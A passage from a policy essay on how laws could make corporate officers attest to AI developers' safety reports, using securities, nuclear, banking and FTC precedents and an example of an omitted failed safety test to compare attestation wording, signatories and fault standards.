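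For an AI report, this would mean that the officer asks the testers or whoever runs the system that collects their results. Asking the testers would be more likely to reveal the twentieth test. The water text is weaker than section 302 in one respect, because the signatory vouches for the system's design but does not have to evaluate whether it works.

The nuclear industry has a stricter standard, though it doesn't depend on a signature. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires the information a licensee gives the regulator, and the records it has to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule has no knowledge qualifier. If an AI law required developers to keep a log of their tests and borrowed this wording, leaving the twentieth test out of the log could be a violation before anyone had drafted the public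 report.

The second half of the nuclear rule has a gap that a drafter should avoid. When a licensee identifies information as significant for public safety or security, it must notify the regulator within two working days. It can violate this duty only if it has identified the information as significant. A developer under a similar rule could therefore escape the duty by never deciding whether a failed test was significant.

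New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies lets an officer sign a truthful statement even when the company has not fully complied. JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that under an earlier version, a company could not certify compliance for the year if it had found any failure to comply, however minor or quickly fixed. Now it can certify "material" compliance or submit an acknowledgment of noncompliance. According to JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again*, the acknowledgment must list every section of the rule with which the company did not materially comply, describe how far it fell short, and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that they are finished.

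An officer who can only certify perfect compliance or refuse to sign has a reason to define failure so narrowly that small problems don't count. With the second form, an AI officer could write that the system for collecting test results had failed in June, that staff had since recovered all but two of the missing results, and that the repair would be complete by September. A company might come to treat the acknowledgment as routine and submit one every year. To discourage this, a legislature could require companies to publish the acknowledgment and penalize those that miss their own repair dates.

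### False statements and omissions

Section 302's second paragraph closely resembles Rule 10b-5(b), a rule against securities fraud that the US Supreme Court interpreted in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* in April 2024. Moab, an investor, complained that Macquarie had concealed the effect of a new international shipping rule on a subsidiary's oil storage business. Macquarie had not disclosed how much of that storage was for No. 6 fuel oil, a heavy type, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P*. A separate regulation, Item 303, required certain disclosures in Macquarie's filings, and Moab argued that breaking it was enough for a fraud claim.

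The Court unanimously disagreed. According to Justia's summary of *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P* (2024), failing to disclose information that Item 303 requires can't support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b) unless the omission makes a statement misleading. The rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Faegre Drinker notes that the Court contrasted it with section 11(a) of the Securities Act, which covers the document a company files before selling shares to the public and also creates liability for omitting a material fact that the law requires in that document.

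Powell (2024), in *Pure omissions cannot support private securities fraud claims without misleading statements*, points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce Item 303 against pure omissions after the decision. Investors can also still sue when a missing disclosure turns a company's statement into a half-truth.

The case concerned private securities suits, so it would not bind a court applying an AI statute. But a judge who found the same words in such a statute might well read them in the same way. Consider an officer who signed the equivalent of section 302's second paragraph for one of these reports:

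- The report lists the nineteen successful network tests. Readers will assume that the list is complete, so leaving out the twentieth probably makes it a half-truth.
- The report mentions that staff evaluated the model for cyber risk, but gives no results. The state could still argue that this is misleading, though with more difficulty.
- The report never mentions cyber risk. This is a pure omission, and the attestation is true.

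The officer risks less liability when the report contains less. If the report leaves out a required test summary, the company might still be fined, but the officer did not attest that the summary was there. A drafter could close this gap by copying section 11(a) and having the officer attest that the report omits no material fact that the law requires it to contain.

Omissions are also harder to investigate than false statements. Anyone who reads a false sentence can question it, but to prove an omission, an investigator has to learn that the missing fact exists, show that the report should have included it and show that it was material. A statutory list of contents establishes what the report should have included, and a complete log of tests helps the investigator find missing facts.

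### When an opinion can mislead

An officer who signs a report saying "We judge catastrophic risk to be low" might be liable if the tests suggested otherwise. A developer could argue that this judgment can't be true or false in quite the way that a test count can, but the Supreme Court (2015) rejected a similar argument in *Omnicare*, a section 11 case about a company's stated belief that it was obeying the law.

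The Court held that an opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can create liability in other ways. Anyone who states an opinion also asserts that they hold it, so a company that says it believes catastrophic risk is low makes a false statement if it does not believe that. An opinion may also contain a false statement of fact. For example, "Because the safeguards held in every network test, we judge catastrophic risk to be low" contains one if the safeguards failed any of those tests.

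The company may sincerely hold the opinion and still mislead readers about its basis. A reasonable investor expects that an opinion "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time", according to the decision quoted in SEC Actions' *Omnicare*. The company can therefore be liable if it omits material facts about what it knew or how it investigated the matter, and those facts conflict with what the reader would take from the opinion.

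One failed test in twenty might not be enough to make the statement misleading. Readers know that judging risk involves weighing good results against bad ones, and the safeguards might have failed under conditions that no real user would meet. The case that the statement is misleading is stronger if staff tested only an earlier version of the model, if nobody tested for biological misuse, or if the head of testing had written that the risk was high. A reader would take "we judge" to mean that somebody had examined the released model and that the people best placed to know broadly agreed.

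*Omnicare* refers to information in the company's possession, which could include a result the testing team never shared. An attestation that covers only what the officer knew would be narrower. To keep the wider test, a statute could have the officer attest, after reasonable inquiry, that the judgment is consistent with the company's information.

Under *Macquarie*, the officer may be safer if the developer deletes the sentence about low risk from the report. The omitted facts may make that sentence a half-truth, but without it they may be treated as pure omissions. A law that penalizes misleading judgments should therefore require the developer to state its judgment.

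It should also require a definition of "low". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies, and all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The companies tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving conditions that an outsider could check, so an officer could sign almost any sentence containing them.

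### Compliance with a self-written framework

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* suggests that developers certify compliance with their own safety frameworks. Each developer would name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for compliance, and would separately confirm before release that it had put the framework into practice. The proposal would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. The ban wouldn't cover everything in a system card, so it would apply to leaving out the twentieth test only if the omission made a statement about compliance misleading.

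A more basic weakness is that the developer writes the framework and can change it. Suppose that in March a framework contains the sentence "Outside experts will test our safeguards before release." By August the release is late and no outside expert has started testing. The company changes "will" to "may" and releases the model. In September an officer can truthfully attest that the company followed its framework.

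Real frameworks have changed in much this way, though nobody has shown that the companies were trying to permit a particular release. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. The August version dropped a commitment to have outside teams test the company's safeguards. xAI also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may notify" them.

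Google DeepMind's revisions show how a requirement can become almost impossible to break. Version 2.0 of its framework said the company "will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, through adversarial testing and revised threat models. Version 3.0 says the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". An earlier threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the later one refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Evidence could have shown that an officer had breached the old wording, but it is hard to imagine evidence that would prove a breach of the new wording.

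In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) goes further and claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding federal standards and does not go through the individual cases there, so the textual comparison by Stelling and colleagues is better evidence, although it covers only two companies in detail.

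Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a framework. They may find that a test does not measure what they thought it did, and they can simplify the public text while improving their internal practice. When Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, it published a long explanation. California also requires large developers to publish material changes to a framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so readers can see what changed. But even if the justification is poor, an officer can still truthfully attest that the company complies with the new version.

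This kind of attestation also places the heaviest burden on the developers that promise most. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere's the lowest, 8 per cent. These scores measure what the documents contain, not how safely the companies behave. An officer whose company makes few specific promises can sign with little risk, while one whose company makes dozens may have to account for them all and may ask the drafters to remove some.

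A drafter can deal with some of this by having the officer attest to compliance with the framework in force when testing of the model began and list every change since then. The company could still revise its framework, but it could not quietly use the revision to excuse a step it had already missed.

Someone other than the developer has to set a minimum standard to keep a framework from being weak at the outset. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation, separates compliance (whether a developer follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework meets federal standards). An officer can reasonably attest to compliance, but ARI would have the government judge adequacy.

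### Liability and guarded text

The objection that nervous officers will publish less gains force from *Macquarie*, which gives them a legal reason to delete a doubtful sentence.

There is some evidence that developers keep legally binding promises apart from voluntary ones. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The voluntary policy contained the pause commitment that Anthropic later removed. A company could have an innocent reason for this separation, since a statute may require headings that do not suit the company's own policy. But the separation also lets a company put its more ambitious promises in a document where a false statement of compliance may carry less legal risk.

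The evidence that liability itself makes the text vaguer is weaker. Stelling and colleagues found discretionary phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most frameworks, especially where companies describe when they would pause development. But the xAI and Google DeepMind revisions came before SB 53 and its penalties took effect, although both companies could see that legislation was coming. No officer had to sign these frameworks, so signatures did not cause their vagueness. An attestation duty could still make frameworks vaguer. To find out, researchers would need to count the specific, checkable promises in each document before and after the duty began.

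The best reply to the objection is to have the law specify what the report must contain instead of leaving that to the developer. If the law requires the number of tests, the number of failures and the conditions of each failure, an officer can't make the report safer to sign by leaving them out. A missing entry would be a violation, about as easy to prove as a false number. The air-permit regulation works this way, and even requires a list of the activities that are exempt because of their size.

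The duty should also cover tests that the report does not otherwise discuss. For each one, the developer would give a line with the date, the subject and the result, or the reason staff stopped the test or left the result out. Anthropic's proposal contains a limited version of this. It would let a developer redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information but require it to identify and briefly justify any redaction or omission in the public version.

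Publishing every failure could help an attacker. If a failed test showed how to get past a safeguard, the public list might give only the test's subject and result, and the regulator could receive the rest. A list of required contents also goes out of date quickly in AI. Next year's most important risk may not be on it, so a drafter would still need a general clause on material omissions.

Officers may also disclose more if they are not penalized for candour. The section of ARI's proposal on automating AI research would protect developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith, and would never penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. The same rule would suit an attestation law. An officer who reported the failed test would face no penalty for the report, though the company might still be held responsible for releasing the model.

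### A report with forty claims

Suppose the report from the earlier example makes 40 factual claims, all true. Claim 17 is that the safeguards held in 19 tests of network intrusion. The report omits the 20th test, which the safeguards failed.

An investigator who checked all 40 claims against the company's records would find no errors. If one claim had been false, checking ten at random would have had a 25 per cent chance of including it. But checking the claims will not reveal the failed test missing from the report unless somebody notices it in the same records. To look for omissions, the investigator has to start with the 20 test records and check them against the report. Ten records chosen at random would have a 50 per cent chance of including the failed test.

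Here is a weak attestation for that report:

> To the best of my knowledge, the statements in this report are true in all material respects, and the company followed its frontier AI framework in preparing it.

This does not clearly cover the omission. The 40 claims are true, and the framework may not require the developer to publish every failure. A prosecutor could argue that claim 17 is a half-truth and therefore not "true in all material respects", but the officer would reply that nineteen tests did succeed. If the officer never heard about the twentieth test, the officer also has a defence under the knowledge qualifier.

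A stronger version might read:

> I have reviewed this report. I have asked the people responsible for testing the model which tests they ran, stopped or left out. After that inquiry, I attest that:
>
> 1. The statements of fact in this report are true and not misleading.
> 2. Annex A lists every test of catastrophic risk that the company began on this model, including those that the model or its safeguards failed and those that staff stopped early.
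> 3. The report omits no other material fact that the law requires it to contain.
> 4. The company believes each judgment in this report. Each judgment is consistent with the information the company has, and the report describes the basis for it and any serious disagreement among the staff who made it.
> 5. Within the past 90 days, I evaluated the company's procedures for collecting test results. They worked, except for the failures listed in Annex B.
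> 6. The company followed the framework in force when testing began, except for the departures listed in Annex C, which also lists every later change to that framework.
>
> If I learn that any of this was wrong when I signed it, I will promptly correct it in public.

An investigator can prove the statement false from the second clause alone, by comparing the 20 records with the 19 entries in Annex A. The investigator doesn't have to prove that the failure was material, or that any of the 40 claims misled a reader. The first and fourth clauses may also be false, but lawyers could argue about them for months. The fault standard determines whether an officer who asked the right questions and received a dishonest answer should be liable for the false list.

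The strong version also lets an officer sign honestly when the news is bad. If staff lost two results in June, the officer can list the loss in Annex B, much as a New York bank's executives can acknowledge noncompliance. The company can shorten the report to ten claims, but the twentieth test would still have to appear in the annex.

Developers could try to avoid the second clause by choosing what counts as a "test". A team that expected an embarrassing result might call its work an exploration, or combine twenty trials into one assessment and report a single overall success. To prevent this, the statute could define a test as any trial in which staff recorded whether the model could cause a listed harm or whether a safeguard prevented it, and could require a separate entry for each set of conditions. The annex for a model that went through thousands of automated trials would be a very long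 table. Few members of the public would read it, but an investigator could use a computer to compare it with the company's logs.

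## Choosing who signs

The value of the strong attestation, which begins "I have reviewed this report", depends on who signs it. A developer's chief executive can delay a release or order the drafters to put the twentieth test back into the report, but may never hear that the test took place. The head of safety or security probably knows about the test but may not be able to delay the release. If the law requires a signature from someone who can't change the decision, it may only settle in advance whom investigators will blame. If the signatory doesn't know the facts, readers will trust a report that nobody well-informed has vouched for.

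### Authority, knowledge, budget and access to the board

A drafter can ask four questions about a candidate. Can this person hold back the report, or the model, until the report is right? Do they see the testers' own results, including those from tests that staff stopped early, or only a summary? Can they pay to repeat a failed test without asking the executive whose launch depends on it? Can they take a disagreement to the board without going through the chief executive, who may be able to dismiss them?

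American pollution rules use similar criteria. Under the air-permit regulation, a company's "responsible official" is normally its president, secretary, treasurer or a vice-president in charge of a main business function. The official can delegate the signature to whoever runs the plant, but the regulator must approve this first if the plant is small. The water-permit rules let a plant manager sign only if the manager makes the decisions that govern the plant, including recommending major investments, and can ensure that the plant has systems for gathering complete and accurate information.

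An AI law could borrow this condition and accept the head of safety's signature only if that person has the power to hold back a release. A company that wanted its head of safety to sign would then have to grant that power.

If only one person can sign, the chief executive is the better choice. A chief executive who doesn't know about the twentieth test can ask, but asking won't give a head of safety the power to delay a release. However, the chief executive of a large developer has to rely on summaries of thousands of trials and may also have the most to gain from launching on time.

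### Designs already in use

Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign, so a company can't choose more convenient signatories. Pairing them makes sense because the chief financial officer runs the department that produces the figures. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is the head of safety, but that job has no standard title or powers, and a company could leave it vacant.

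Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, assigns responsibility by activity. Its rules list prescribed responsibilities, and a bank must give each one to a senior manager approved by the regulators. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how the responsibilities fit together. Managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the rules. A manager can therefore be liable for running a department badly even if everything they signed was true.

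Such a map for an AI developer would name in advance the people responsible for the test log, the transparency report and the decision to release the model. An investigator looking into the missing test could start with the person responsible for the log.

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* leaves more of the choice to the company. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, formally demands information from an online service, it may require the company to name a senior manager in its response. The company must choose someone whom it considers senior and who can reasonably be expected to be in a position to ensure compliance. It must also tell the manager that they have been named and explain the possible consequences. This power has been in force since January 2024.

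Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a manager named by the company can be liable without signing anything. The manager commits an offence if the company commits one of several information offences and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. Not knowing that the company had named them is a defence. When the law was still a bill, barristers at Fountain Court (2023) called the offence a "highly unusual form of individual criminal liability".

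The duty works better for answers to a regulator's questions than for public reports. Ofcom can ask for a particular set of records, and the named manager knows which answer they have to get right. But the manager can be liable only if the company has committed an offence. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* explains that a company commits the false-information offence if it acts knowingly or recklessly. If the company left the twentieth test out of its answer through mere carelessness, neither it nor the manager would have committed that offence.

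### Facebook's two levels of signature

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Facebook, now Meta, for breaking an earlier order on users' privacy. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) imposed a $5 billion penalty and required regular certification of compliance. Every quarter, Mark Zuckerberg and one or more compliance officers must certify that the company's privacy program meets the order's requirements in all material respects, and that the company has corrected or disclosed to the FTC any material noncompliance it knows of. Once a year they must also certify compliance with the whole order.

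A committee of independent directors has to approve the compliance officers, and only a majority of that committee can remove them. Zuckerberg therefore couldn't fire a compliance officer for refusing to sign. This addresses one weakness of having a subordinate sign, though it doesn't give the officer the power to stop a product.

Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), the three of five commissioners who voted for the settlement, wrote in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* that Zuckerberg and the compliance officers would certify "independently", and that a false certification would expose them to civil and criminal penalties. The order's text is less clear on both points. It requires the company to provide "its certification", which the officers sign "on behalf of" the company, and it defines the chief executive as someone acting solely in an official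 capacity. An AI statute could avoid this ambiguity by requiring each signatory to make a separate statement in their own name.

The order also requires Zuckerberg to rely solely on his personal knowledge, internal certifications from knowledgeable staff, summaries of the privacy reviews and material issues in incident reports. In an AI law, this rule would have the same weakness as a knowledge qualifier.

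Choosing the right officer to sign can't make up for a weak standard. Rohit Chopra, one of the two commissioners who voted against the settlement, thought the signatures would achieve little. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), he called the chief executive's certification "laudable, but limited", because Zuckerberg had to certify only that the company had followed certain procedures and that he was unaware of any material noncompliance. Sarbanes-Oxley certifications, by contrast, refer to accounting standards. Chopra made a similar complaint about the compliance officers, who had to ensure that staff completed the paperwork but didn't have to meet any target for protecting users.

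### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system. Online banking, telephone banking and branch systems failed, and 1.9 million customers suffered disruption that took at least eight months to resolve. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes how the bank had decided it was ready for the move. The regulator fined only one person in that notice, Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer.

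Sabadell, a Spanish bank, had planned the move when it bid for TSB. Its technology subsidiary, SABIS, built the new system with 85 subcontractors. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB, where he became responsible for supervising it.

On 4 April 2018, SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready. Three had replied by the next day, when SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident about the migration. Most of the suppliers' assurances listed unfinished tasks or tests, and the PRA found that they were partly statements of what the suppliers expected to happen.

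TSB's senior executives each signed an attestation that their own department was ready. The attestations were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. In it, he reported SABIS's assurance that it would be ready and concluded, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He had not asked for an updated confirmation, and SABIS was itself relying on its suppliers. The board's papers ran to 972 pages but did not include SABIS's letter, so the board relied on Abarca's paragraph.

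The same chain could form at an AI developer if a contractor told the head of safety that the network tests had gone well, the head of safety told the chief executive, and nobody asked for the results. The chief executive would have a signed assurance from an expert but still not know about the twentieth test.

The PRA set Abarca's penalty at £116,600, which was 15 per cent of his annual income of about £777,000. Settling early reduced it to £81,620. The PRA fined TSB £18.9 million and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it £29.75 million, a total of £48.65 million, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023). TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

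Abarca's fine was about a tenth of his gross pay for a year, and the notice named him. The bank's fine was about 600 times larger, but its owner bore the cost, so comparing the amounts can mislead. The PRA found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly, and it used his attestation as part of the evidence. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

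### When a subordinate takes the blame

Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive during the migration, left the bank in September 2018. Neither regulator appears to have published a penalty against him or any director. This doesn't prove that they escaped responsibility, because the regulators may have concluded that they acted reasonably, and British regulators often close investigations without announcing them.

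Still, Abarca did not cause the failure alone. The bank's executive committee approved the main decisions. In January 2018 the bank's risk department warned the committee that migrating in April would probably mean departing from some of the principles meant to keep the project safe. The board had ultimate oversight, and the PRA's case against TSB was that the bank as a whole had relied too heavily on a company in its own group.

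On the other hand, Abarca had more authority than the usual scapegoat. He designed and managed the migration, and he played a major part in postponing it from November 2017. He also vouched for SABIS knowing that it had unfinished work. The fine therefore seems fair for what he did, but it leaves open whether anyone above him should also have been fined.

Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that the PRA made direct findings about the assurance Abarca gave the board. It leaves open for future cases whether a senior manager might also be liable for misconduct by people below them. If enforcement depends on direct findings of this kind, the executive who signed the specific statement would be the easiest to punish, and someone who had only approved the schedule would be harder to punish.

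If an AI law required only the head of safety to sign, a subordinate could take the blame for the chief executive's decision, even if nobody planned it that way. Suppose the head of safety asks for two more weeks to investigate the twentieth test. The chief executive refuses, and to avoid a confrontation the head of safety signs a report that lists only the other nineteen. An investigator can prove that the head of safety signed a false list, but would need emails or a witness to implicate the chief executive, who signed nothing.

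The head of safety would still deserve some blame for signing. But the law should make refusal a realistic choice. It could require the company to send the regulator any written refusal along with the report, and to get a board committee's approval before dismissing anyone who refused. Whoever approves the release should sign too, so that an investigator has a statement from the person who made the decision.

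The Facebook settlement, by contrast, required Zuckerberg to certify future compliance but released the company's officers and directors from claims over past breaches of the earlier order. Chopra objected that his colleagues had cited no deposition of Zuckerberg or any other officer or director. Simons and colleagues answered that the FTC got more from the settlement than it could realistically have won in court, and that naming an individual as a defendant was only a means of getting such terms. Both points have some force, because a duty to certify future compliance can change how a chief executive behaves but doesn't establish what the executive knew about past breaches.

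### One signature or several

Some invented numbers show why two signatures could work better than one. Suppose the chief executive has a 30 per cent chance of learning about the twentieth test and, once aware of it, a 95 per cent chance of getting it into the report. The head of safety has a 90 per cent chance of knowing about the test but only a 40 per cent chance of getting it into the report.

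| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that the report includes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chief executive signs | 0.30 × 0.95 | 29% |
| Only the head of safety signs | 0.90 × 0.40 | 36% |
| Both sign, but neither talks to the other | 1 − (0.715 × 0.64) | 54% |
| The head of safety reports what they know to the chief executive, who then signs | 0.90 × 0.95 | 86% |

The calculation assumes that each signatory wants a complete report and, in the third row, that their chances are independent. Most of the gain comes from making the two signatories talk to each other. A law should therefore require the head of safety to sign first and to give the chief executive the full list of tests and any disagreements about them. If the two sign the same page on the same afternoon, the second signature may add very little.

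A layered arrangement extends this to more people. Its danger is that everyone relies on someone else, as happened at TSB, where most of the executives' attestations were word-for-word the same. The law can reduce that danger by giving each signatory something different to vouch for. For a large AI developer, the strong attestation might divide like this:

| Signatory | What they attest to | What they need |
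|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | The list of tests is complete, and the report describes any serious disagreement about the results | The original test records and protection from dismissal |
| Head of security | The report accurately describes how the company protects the model and what breaches it has found | Access to incident records and a budget for further checks |
| Chief executive | The whole report is true and complete, the controls work, and the model was ready for release on this basis | Both heads' statements, and enough time to question them |

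The chief executive would still have to vouch for the whole report, including the parts the other two had signed. Otherwise, if the report omitted something that fell between safety and security, every signatory's statement could still be true. More junior staff might give internal sub-certifications, which the signatories should treat as evidence while still asking their own questions.

A small developer may not have separate heads of safety and security. One person could then make both statements, and if the chief executive also runs the testing, a single signature may be enough. The disclosures would then lack a second person's judgment, but creating a job just to get another signature wouldn't fix that.

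### A founder who controls the votes

A chief executive who controls most of the shareholder votes can replace directors who disagree, so nobody else in the company can be relied on to overrule that person. The chief executive must therefore sign the safety disclosures. A signature from the head of safety gives less assurance at such a company unless its rules protect that person's job.

At the time of the FTC settlement, Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60 per cent of Facebook's votes. Simons and colleagues explained that removing members of the new privacy committee for their good-faith work on it required two-thirds of shareholders' votes, so Zuckerberg couldn't do it alone. Chopra considered this protection weak because companies rarely remove directors mid-term, and Zuckerberg's votes could decide the next election of directors, including those who nominate the committee's members. The committee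 also had no power to veto management's decisions.

Chopra's argument shows that the committee could not control Zuckerberg. But it was still of some use to a compliance officer who refused to sign, because Zuckerberg could not simply dismiss the officer right away, and the committee would have time to hear the officer's reasons. An AI law could also have those reasons sent to the regulator, whose members a company's founder can't vote out.

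A founder might also give up the title of chief executive but still decide when models are released. The Facebook order partly addresses this by covering any officer with the duties of a principal executive, regardless of title. A controlling shareholder who holds no office could still escape it. A statute could reach that person by requiring a signature from anyone who approved the release or had the power to override the person who did.

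### A model built by several companies

In a corporate group, the facts can be divided among several companies. xAI created the chatbot Grok, and the social network X embedded a version of it in its platform, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. When people used Grok's account on X to make sexual deepfakes, Ofcom (2026) investigated X and explained the limits of how the Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots. *X, X.AI face parallel UK probes over Grok* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the UK's privacy regulator had opened its own investigation into both companies.

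Suppose a similar group divides the twenty network tests. The laboratory company runs twelve on the model itself, and the platform company runs eight on the finished product, including the one that fails. If only the laboratory company counts as the developer, its officer can truthfully attest that the report lists every test the laboratory ran, even if the report omits the failed test.

The attestation should therefore cover tests by "the company or any affiliate". The Facebook order defined the company to include WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, for the purposes of its privacy program. Each company's head of testing could sign for its own tests, but one officer with authority over all the companies should sign for the combined report. That officer will often be the parent company's chief executive. If a subsidiary controls the release, its chief executive should sign as well, because the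 parent's officers may not know what changed in the final weeks before release.

A company should check a supplier's work even when both have the same owner. The Prudential Regulation Authority applies its outsourcing rules to suppliers inside the same group, and it found that TSB had relied too much on SABIS partly because they shared an owner. An officer who signs for a combined AI report should get the actual results from the other companies, not just a letter expressing confidence.

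### When a director should sign

Directors are part-time, and most can't check thousands of test results. TSB's board received its 972-page memorandum on the day of the final decision. If a director had signed for everything in it, the signature would have shown mainly that the director trusted the people who wrote it.

A director should sign when the board or one of its committees approves the release, because the directors made that decision themselves. The committee's chair could attest that its members saw the full list of failed tests before they voted, heard any objection from the head of safety, and recorded why they went ahead. An investigator could check each claim against the minutes.

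An independent director should also sign if the chief executive controls the votes, even when the board doesn't approve each release. The Facebook order requires the privacy committee to meet the company's outside assessor every quarter without management present. An AI developer's committee could meet the heads of safety and security in the same way, and a director could then attest to when they met and whether any disagreement remained. That director should not have to vouch for the decision to release the model unless the committee had the power to stop it.

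## Setting the fault standard

Suppose the chief executive signs the strong attestation for the 40-claim report, but Annex A lists only nineteen tests. The attestation is false, but the chief executive's liability depends on the fault standard, which is the state of mind or lack of care that someone has to prove. Calls for accountability can leave out the fault standard. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that people whose AI does illegal things "should either face liability or criminal sanction", but he did not specify what those people would need to have known.

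The false list could have come about in at least three ways:

- The chief executive knew. The head of testing had reported the failure a week before.
- The chief executive ignored a warning. An engineer had emailed that some network results seemed to be missing from the draft, and the chief executive read the email and did nothing.
- The chief executive never asked. Nobody mentioned the twentieth test, and the chief executive signed without questioning anyone.

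Existing laws on investment and food safety would treat these three people very differently.

### Knowing and wilful false certification

Besides the section 302 certification, Sarbanes-Oxley requires a shorter one under section 906. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that each periodic report with financial statements fully complies with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

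The certification has no knowledge qualifier because Congress put the knowledge requirement in the penalty clause. Investors therefore get an unqualified statement, but an officer who signs a false one by mistake has not committed this crime. An AI law could likewise leave "to the best of my knowledge" out of the attestation and require knowledge only in the penalty clause.

Both levels require knowledge, so "willfully" must add something. In *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, prosecutors charged the former chief executive of HealthSouth, a healthcare company, with three counts at the higher level. They accepted that they had to prove that he knew the reports contained materially false information, that he falsely certified them, that he knew the law forbade this, and that he intended to break the law. The judge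 agreed that the law required this "stringent level of proof". A jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005.

Scrushy had also argued that section 906 was unconstitutionally vague. The judge rejected this argument in November 2004, in what Law Journal Newsletters' *Compliance Hotline* (2004) described as the first ruling on the question. She reasoned that "material", "fairly presents" and "willfully" already had established meanings in law or accounting. An AI law that made it a crime to certify falsely that a report "fairly presents" a model's risks would be easier to challenge, because AI has no comparable practice to give the phrase a settled meaning. Attaching the criminal penalty to the list of tests would be safer.

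Under this standard, the chief executive who knew of the failure is guilty at the lower level. To convict at the higher level, prosecutors must also prove that the chief executive knew signing was illegal. A warning on the form, like the one on water permits, would make that easier to prove.

The chief executive who ignored the email suspected a problem but didn't know of one. Prosecutors could argue wilful blindness. The Supreme Court described this in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, as believing that a fact very probably exists and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Ignoring an email might not be deliberate enough, and the chief executive who never asked is not guilty.

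### Intent or recklessness

Rule 10b-5 prohibits fraudulent schemes and business practices that operate as a fraud, as well as the false and misleading statements at issue in *Macquarie* (eCFR, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, 1948). The rule does not mention a state of mind, but the Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that carelessness was not enough and that investors must prove scienter.

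The Court left open whether recklessness would count. Federal appeals courts have since accepted it, usually defining it as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates an obvious danger of misleading people. The chief executive who read the engineer's email would probably meet that definition, because the engineer had questioned the list that the chief executive then called complete. The case for recklessness would be weaker if the engineer had written only that the report seemed "too rosy". The chief executive who never asked was careless but probably not reckless, unless the gap was obvious, for example because the company had already announced it would run twenty tests.

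A claimant who sues over a false statement must also show that the defendant made it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), investors complained that the prospectuses of several mutual funds gave the false impression that the funds' adviser would curb market timing, a trading strategy that harms a fund's other investors. The adviser was closely involved in preparing the prospectuses but was legally separate from the funds. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the person or entity with "ultimate authority" over a statement makes it. The majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who drafts a speech but does not control whether the speaker delivers it.

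Under the same rule, the testers and lawyers who drafted the AI report would not be its makers. An officer's signature would help to identify the maker, because the Court treated attribution as strong evidence of who made a statement. The signature might not be conclusive if the head of safety signed the report but the chief executive had the final say over it.

*Janus* also leaves a gap when the person who intends to deceive is not the person who makes the false statement. Suppose the head of testing deliberately hides the failed test from the chief executive, who then signs the disclosure in good faith. Unlike private investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pursue people who substantially assist someone else's violation, but an innocent chief executive may not have committed a violation to assist.

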